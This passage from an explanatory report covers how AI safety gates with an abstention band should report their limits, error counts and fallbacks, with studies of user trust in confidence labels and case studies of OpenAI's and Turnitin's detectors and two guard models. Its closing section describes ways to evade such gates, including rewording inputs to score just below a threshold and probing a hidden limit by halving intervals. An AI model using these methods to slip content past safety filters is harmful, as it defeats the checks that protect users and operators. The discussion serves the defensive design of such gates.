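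To show that the familiarity test helps, the operator has to compare it with a wider band that sends the same number of outputs to the fallback. Suppose a gate passes 9,000 outputs, 90 of them risky. The familiarity test flags 500 of these, including 40 risky ones, while widening the band by 500 outputs would catch only 10 risky ones. With the earlier penalties of 100 for passing a risky output and 2 for abstaining, either change adds 1,000 in abstention penalties. The familiarity test avoids 4,000 in penalties for risky outputs, a net gain of 3,000, while the wider band avoids 1,000 and only breaks even. If the 500 flagged outputs included only 5 risky ones, the test would be no better than choosing outputs at random.

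This comparison requires labels for outputs that the gate would have passed, including some from rare groups. The data used to train the familiarity test should leave out at least one rare group, because it will also lack the next unfamiliar kind of input. The operator should also measure coverage in each group, because a test that flags every Welsh message prevents confident errors in Welsh by sending every Welsh speaker to the fallback. The fallback's error rate on the flagged outputs should be measured too, since the same inputs may be unfamiliar to a stronger model.

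The closest existing evidence comes from Wagner, who combined a threshold on answer confidence with one on a probe for whether the question was answerable. The gate could let through at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and at most half of those the model would get wrong. On one split of the data, with Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds let through 12 of the 16 questions the model could answer correctly, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone and 13 for a single score that combined both signals. All three methods met the limits.

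When Wagner repeated the procedure on 100 random splits, the two-threshold gate was certified 68 times with Llama but only 18 times with Gemma 2 2B. An operator should therefore include a fused score in the comparison and repeat the comparison on several splits before relying on either design.

A familiarity test would still miss confident errors about familiar subjects. It would not flag the false claim that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*, because Fleming and the novel are both well known. To catch that error, the system would have to check the answer itself, either against a source or with a second model that does not share the mistake.

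## How to tell users where the band lies

Even a gate with several signals will let some confident errors through, so the people who rely on it need to know how far to trust its decisions. An operator who knows this can move the limits, change the fallback or switch to another guard, but the person using the chatbot sees only an answer, a refusal or a delay.

The operator needs figures to compare one pair of limits with another. Suppose lowering the lower limit from 0.2 to 0.1 would catch three more unsafe replies a week and send 200 more replies to reviewers. The operator can use those two numbers to decide whether the change is worth the staff time. A developer who sells the gate should supply counts for several pairs of limits or, better, the labelled test scores, from which the operator can calculate the counts for any pair.

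Few users could act on a limit of 0.2. They need to know whether anyone has checked the answer, why a reply is late, and how to challenge a refusal. If the wasp-nest reply scores 0.47 and goes to a reviewer, a message such as "A member of staff is checking this reply, usually within an hour" helps the person waiting, unlike "Risk score: 0.47".

### A model statement of limits

The statement below is for an invented gate on a chatbot that gives household advice. It is addressed to the operator.

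| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Limits | The gate passes replies that score below 0.2 and blocks those above 0.8. The rest go to a reviewer. |
| Share in the band | 300 of 5,000 test replies (6%) |
| Errors | 8 of the 4,650 passed replies were unsafe, and 20 of the 50 blocked replies were safe. |
| Fallback | Support staff review replies on weekdays from 9 to 5. At other times the user gets a refusal. In the test, staff reviewed all 300 replies in the band. They passed 3 of the 22 unsafe ones and blocked 14 of the 278 safe ones. |
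| Sample | The developer chose the limits on 4,000 replies from August 2026 and tested them on 5,000 drawn at random from September's traffic. Two people labelled each reply. The figures apply only to the chatbot and guard versions in use that September. |
| No claim | Replies in Welsh (38 decided in the test) and replies about medicines (11 decided) |
| Meaning of a pass | The score was below 0.2. Nobody has checked that the reply is true or safe. |

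The operator needs to know both limits of the band because they control different errors. The share of replies that fall in the band determines the staffing. At 20,000 replies a day, a 6% share means 1,200 reviews.

Counts are better than percentages here because the same eight errors can look small or large depending on the denominator. They are 0.17% of the passed replies but 13% of the 60 unsafe replies in the test. A reader with the counts can calculate both percentages, or fill in the whole three-by-two table. The counts also show how limited the evidence is. With eight errors among 4,650 passed replies, the true rate could be as high as 0.31%, at 95% confidence.

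The fallback row accounts for a large difference between day and night. When staff are on duty, 11 of the 60 unsafe replies reach users and the system stops 34 of the 4,940 safe ones. At night, when every reply in the band becomes a refusal, 8 unsafe replies reach users and the system stops 298 safe ones. The gate and its limits are the same at both times, but the chatbot is about nine times as likely to refuse a harmless question on a Sunday as when staff are on duty.

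The dates and sampling method let the operator judge whether the figures fit current traffic. For example, the figures would not fit if the developer had chosen test replies because they were difficult.

Without the "no claim" row, a reader would assume that the overall error rate applies to everyone. The gate made no errors on the 38 Welsh replies it decided, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate of up to 7.6%, so advertising the result could mislead users.

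The last row is there because people easily mistake "passed" for "verified". The eight unsafe replies that the gate passed in the test scored below the lower limit, just like the harmless replies it passed. An operator should therefore not put a green tick or the word "checked" next to a passed reply. If the user sees any notice, it could read: "An automatic filter did not stop this reply. Nobody has checked the facts."

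### How people read stated confidence

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is, but an operator who displays a bare percentage should expect all of them.

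The same researchers then ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure medicine. The answer was either right or wrong, and it appeared with one of five indicators of confidence or sources, or with none. Participants rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5.

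People who saw some form of confidence information rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 on average, and those marked low confidence at 3.62. The low-confidence warning thus lowered the rating by only 0.15 points, and people still thought the answer more accurate than not. Each participant saw only one example, so the experiment does not show what people would learn from using such labels for months.

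Participants then found out whether the answer was right, and their trust fell by 1.4 points on average if it was wrong and rose by 0.5 if it was right. Warren and colleagues point out that a wrong answer marked as high confidence reduced trust more than a right answer marked as low confidence, and they suggest erring towards cautious labels. But that comparison mostly reflects whether the answer was right. The label had a much smaller effect. Across right and wrong answers together, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence label and 0.41 after a low-confidence one.

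Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested something closer to an abstention band, because they measured the model's confidence from its token probabilities. In the first experiment, 122 of the study's 301 participants read a model's answers with its usual explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Their estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities, so readers did not get most of the information about errors that those probabilities contained.

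In the second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. People were more confident when the wording was more certain and when the explanation was longer, but longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a statement of only the answer and the model's confidence. An operator who wants users to notice a warning should keep the text around it short.

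The researchers then simulated a rule with two limits. If $p$ is the model's confidence and $\theta_1 < \theta_2$ are the limits, the wording is

$$
\begin{aligned}
p \le \theta_1 &: \text{"not sure"} \\
\theta_1 < p \le \theta_2 &: \text{"somewhat sure"} \\
p > \theta_2 &: \text{"sure"}
\end{aligned}
$$

They applied the rule by keeping only the ratings where the wording a participant had seen happened to match it. With matched wording, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones for all three models tested.

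But people's answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model would have been right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model's answers, even if they understood how uncertain it was. A warning therefore helps most when the user can get help elsewhere, so it should include a next step, such as a telephone number or a link to the source.

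Warnings can improve decisions in some settings. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a pre-registered experiment with 404 people, reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. According to the paper's summary, participants who saw expressions of uncertainty relied less on wrong advice and answered medical questions more accurately, particularly when the wording was in the first person. Warren and colleagues add that the effects in such studies depend heavily on exact phrasing. An operator should test a notice on real users before relying on it.

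More detail about uncertainty does not necessarily help users. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared a baseline with displays of uncertainty for single tokens, relations within the answer and the whole output. Average confidence in the model's answers hardly differed between the four conditions, ranging from 3.44 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. However, people who saw the token-level display agreed with the model more often, and they were more confident in their own answers than people who saw uncertainty about relations. The gate computes its score from token probabilities, but showing them to users may encourage agreement instead of checking.

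### OpenAI's classifier and its "unclear" range

Few providers have published limits as openly as OpenAI did in January 2023 for a tool that estimated whether AI had written a text. The tool was a fine-tuned language model, not a risk gate, but it had a middle range in which it gave no verdict. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases AI text detector for ChatGPT and other models* lists all the limits, with OpenAI's figures for the share of human and AI texts that received each label in a deliberately hard test. The last column below follows from those shares, assuming equal numbers of human and AI texts.

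| Score | Label | Human texts | AI texts | Share of labelled texts written by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | Very unlikely AI | 5% | 2% | 29% |
| 0.1 to 0.45 | Unlikely AI | 15% | 10% | 40% |
| 0.45 to 0.9 | Unclear | 50% | 34% | 40% |
| 0.9 to 0.98 | Possibly AI | 21% | 28% | 57% |
| Above 0.98 | Likely AI | 9% | 26% | 74% |

On this test, 40% of the texts labelled "unlikely" came from AI, the same share as for "unclear". More than a quarter of the texts labelled "very unlikely" also came from AI. The scores were far from calibrated, since texts scoring above 0.98, which were labelled "likely", came from AI only 74% of the time. If only one text in ten had been written by AI, that figure would have been 24%.

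OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reported as its main results that the classifier identified 26% of AI texts and wrongly labelled 9% of human texts as AI. The 9% includes only texts labelled "likely" AI. The classifier labelled another 21% of human texts "possibly AI", which a suspicious teacher might well treat as grounds for an accusation.

OpenAI plainly advised users against making the classifier the main basis for a decision. It said the tool was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and sometimes extremely confident in wrong predictions on text unlike its training data. The AUROC was 0.97 on OpenAI's validation set but 0.66 on the hard set. The warnings let users see how weak the score was but could not make it useful, and OpenAI withdrew the tool for low accuracy on 20 July 2023, less than six months after launch.

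### Turnitin's hidden low scores

Turnitin's AI detector for student essays gives each sentence a score from 0 to 1 and labels the sentence as AI-written if the score is above a threshold that the company does not name. Teachers see the percentage of sentences with that label, and they can easily misread a result of 30% as a 30% chance that the student used AI.

In May 2023, seven weeks after launching the detector, Turnitin (2023) announced that false positives were more common in documents with a result below 20%. It marked those results with an asterisk. It had considered hiding them, but educators objected because they wanted to see them and judge for themselves. According to Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report*, reports generated since 8 July 2024 show only the asterisk in place of any result from 1% to 19%.

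Teachers thus learned that low results were less reliable, but not by how much. K-12 Dive noted at the time that the company had not disclosed the false positive rate it found for results below 20%. Without that rate, a teacher cannot tell whether hiding the numbers protects many students or very few.

Turnitin says its false positive rate, the share of wholly human documents that get a result above 20%, is under 1%. A teacher looking at a flagged essay needs a different figure, the share of flagged essays that are human. Turnitin's statistics allow a rough upper bound on that share. By 14 May 2023, it had processed 38.5 million submissions, and about 3.7 million of them (9.6%) had results above 20%. If 1% of all submissions were false positives, that would be 385,000, or about a tenth of the flags.

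The May 2023 announcement also gave a false positive rate of about 4% for sentences, meaning that about four of every 100 highlighted sentences were written by humans. Turnitin used the same name for the 1% rate, which is the share of human-written documents that were flagged. The announcement also reported that educators had a hard time interpreting Turnitin's metrics.

The company is more open about missed AI text. It explains in its current guidance that it accepts some misses to keep false positives low, and that a document with a 50% result could contain as much as 65% AI writing. It also warns teachers not to act against a student on the result alone.

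### Labels and settings in two guard models

Operators may also not know what a middle label measures. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "controversial" as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement between applications. The label therefore marks a dispute about policy rather than the guard's uncertainty. A guard could assign "controversial" a probability near 1, while assigning a middling probability to an ordinary threat being real.

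To build the "controversial" label, the developers split the training data in two and trained two models on each half, varying the mix of examples so that one leaned towards "safe" and the other towards "unsafe". Each pair then labelled the other half, and texts on which the two models disagreed became "controversial". Such texts lie near the boundary between safe and unsafe, whatever the reason. The label therefore probably mixes disputed content with content that was just hard for the models to classify, and an operator may want different fallbacks for the two.

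The published errors are also hard to use. The report gives F1 scores in a strict mode, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats them as safe. The 8-billion-parameter guard averages 90.0 on English prompts, but a note under the table explains that this average uses the better mode's score on each benchmark. Averaging the same scores within a single mode gives 86.2 for strict and 86.3 for loose, slightly below the 87.0 of the rival guard PolyGuard. An operator has to choose a mode without knowing which benchmark the traffic will resemble, and the loose mode led by 13.9 points on one benchmark while the strict mode led by 15.4 on another.

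OpenGuardrails lets the administrator choose low, medium or high sensitivity, and the meaning of these names is unclear. Wang and Li explain that higher sensitivity means acting on weaker signs of danger, which requires a lower threshold. But their example sets the threshold at 0.7 for "high" and 0.3 for "low", which is backwards if the names refer to sensitivity. An administrator who chose "high" for a children's service, expecting a stricter filter, could get the most permissive of the three settings. Showing the threshold and error counts next to each name would remove the doubt.

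### A medical test without an "indeterminate" result

A statement of limits is useful even when a developer decides against a band. *Analytical Validation of a DNA Methylation Biomarker Test* (Ghosal, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes EsoGuard, a test for Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to oesophageal cancer. Ghosal, Verma and colleagues work for the companies behind the test. The patient swallows a small balloon that collects cells, and a laboratory measures methylation, a chemical change to DNA, in two genes. The result is positive if methylation exceeds 1% in the first gene or 0.5% in the second.

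Before choosing a yes-or-no result, the makers measured how many samples fell near these cut-offs. They estimated a grey zone of 0.58% to 1.95% for the first gene and 0.24% to 1.57% for the second. Of 2,617 samples from routine use, 1.7% were in the grey zone for both genes, which the makers cite as evidence that a yes-or-no result suits nearly everyone.

However, one gene is enough for a positive result, so a sample near the cut-off for a single gene can also be doubtful. The paper lists 12.2% of samples in the grey zone for the first gene and 1.3% for the second. Since 1.3% is less than the 1.7% of samples in both zones, these figures appear to leave out that overlap. The total near at least one cut-off would then be about 15%.

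The makers also compared the test with endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the gullet with a camera. Of 93 patients, 30 had a result in the grey zone for at least one gene. The paper's percentages for those 30, together with the accuracy it gives for what appears to be the same study, imply these counts:

| | Near a cut-off (30) | Clear of both (63) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct positive | 3 | 4 |
| False positive | 12 | 4 |
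| Correct negative | 14 | 55 |
| Missed case | 1 | 0 |

A third of the patients accounted for 13 of the 17 errors, so giving those patients an "indeterminate" result would have caught most of the errors. Ghosal and colleagues rejected this option because a doctor would not know what to do with such a result. They add that a false positive only leads to an endoscopy, which would settle the question.

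Their argument about what the doctor can do is good. If doctors sent all 30 borderline patients for an endoscopy, they would perform 15 more than under the present rule and find one more case, and they would still perform the 12 that are unnecessary under that rule. A third result is worth having only if it leads to a different next step, such as repeating the test. But the makers could keep the yes-or-no result and still tell doctors how close it was to a cut-off. In this small study, 3 of 15 borderline positives had the disease, compared with 4 of 8 clear positives. The operator of a gate with a single threshold could publish the same kind of count for outputs that score close to the threshold.

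### What regulators ask for

In its 2007 guidance on studies of diagnostic tests, the US Food and Drug Administration warns that discarding equivocal results is likely to bias the performance figures. As one option, it suggests calculating the figures twice, counting equivocal results first as positive and then as negative. For the model statement above, counting the band as blocked gives a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 6.0%, while counting it as passed gives a recall of 50% and a false positive rate of 0.4%.

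The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is, which metrics they used, and what known circumstances could affect accuracy. Those instructions go to the organisation that deploys the system, not to the people who receive its answers. A chatbot's gate is not high-risk just because it filters content, but it may be part of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The accuracy requirement does not specify how to count abstentions, so a provider could report accuracy on decided cases alone unless the deploying organisation asks about the abstentions too.

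### Whether published limits help people evade the gate

The main objection to publishing the limits is that attackers can use them. Someone who knows that the gate passes everything below 0.2 could reword a harmful request until it scores 0.19.

This works only if the attacker can see the score. If the guard runs on the operator's own servers and returns no numbers, the figure 0.2 is useless to an outsider. If the operator uses an open-weight guard, the attacker can run a copy and read every score, but can then also find the limit without being told. Sending texts with known scores, seeing which ones get through, and halving the remaining interval each time locates a limit to within 0.01 in seven attempts. Keeping the limit secret adds a small delay, which may matter if the operator suspends accounts after a few blocked requests.

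People can often evade a gate just by seeing its outcomes. Anyone could paste a text into OpenAI's classifier, read the label, edit the text and try again, and OpenAI warned that people could evade the tool by editing. Knowing that "unclear" began at 0.45 would have helped them little.

Users can sometimes exploit a public rule directly. Turnitin's report hides results from 1% to 19%, so an essay with 100 assessed sentences can contain 19 flagged ones without the report showing a number or a highlight. A student who knows this can plan to stay below 20%. Turnitin does not publish the threshold for a single sentence, but it does report error rates for documents and sentences.

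The same division would work for a gate. The public version of the model statement could omit the limits row and the score in the last row, and keep everything else. The share of replies in the band does not reveal the limits unless the reader also knows how the scores of ordinary traffic are distributed. The operator, who must be able to move the limits, would get the full version.

Error rates are harder to check when the band's limits are undisclosed, but most of the difficulty comes from secret test data. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) makes this complaint about AI-text detectors, whose makers rely on proprietary data and methods. It therefore audits three commercial detectors and one open-source detector, counting the human texts each wrongly flagged and the AI texts each missed. An auditor can test a gate the same way, without knowing its limits, by sending it labelled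 texts and recording whether it passes, blocks or abstains.

The "no claim" row may help an attacker more than the limits do, because it identifies inputs on which nobody has tested the gate properly. Before publishing it, the operator can send all such inputs to the fallback, so that the row for Welsh reads "always reviewed by staff". Leaving the row out would protect very little, because an attacker can try a dozen languages in an afternoon. It would also prevent a Welsh speaker who asks only one question from learning that the error rate was measured almost entirely on English.
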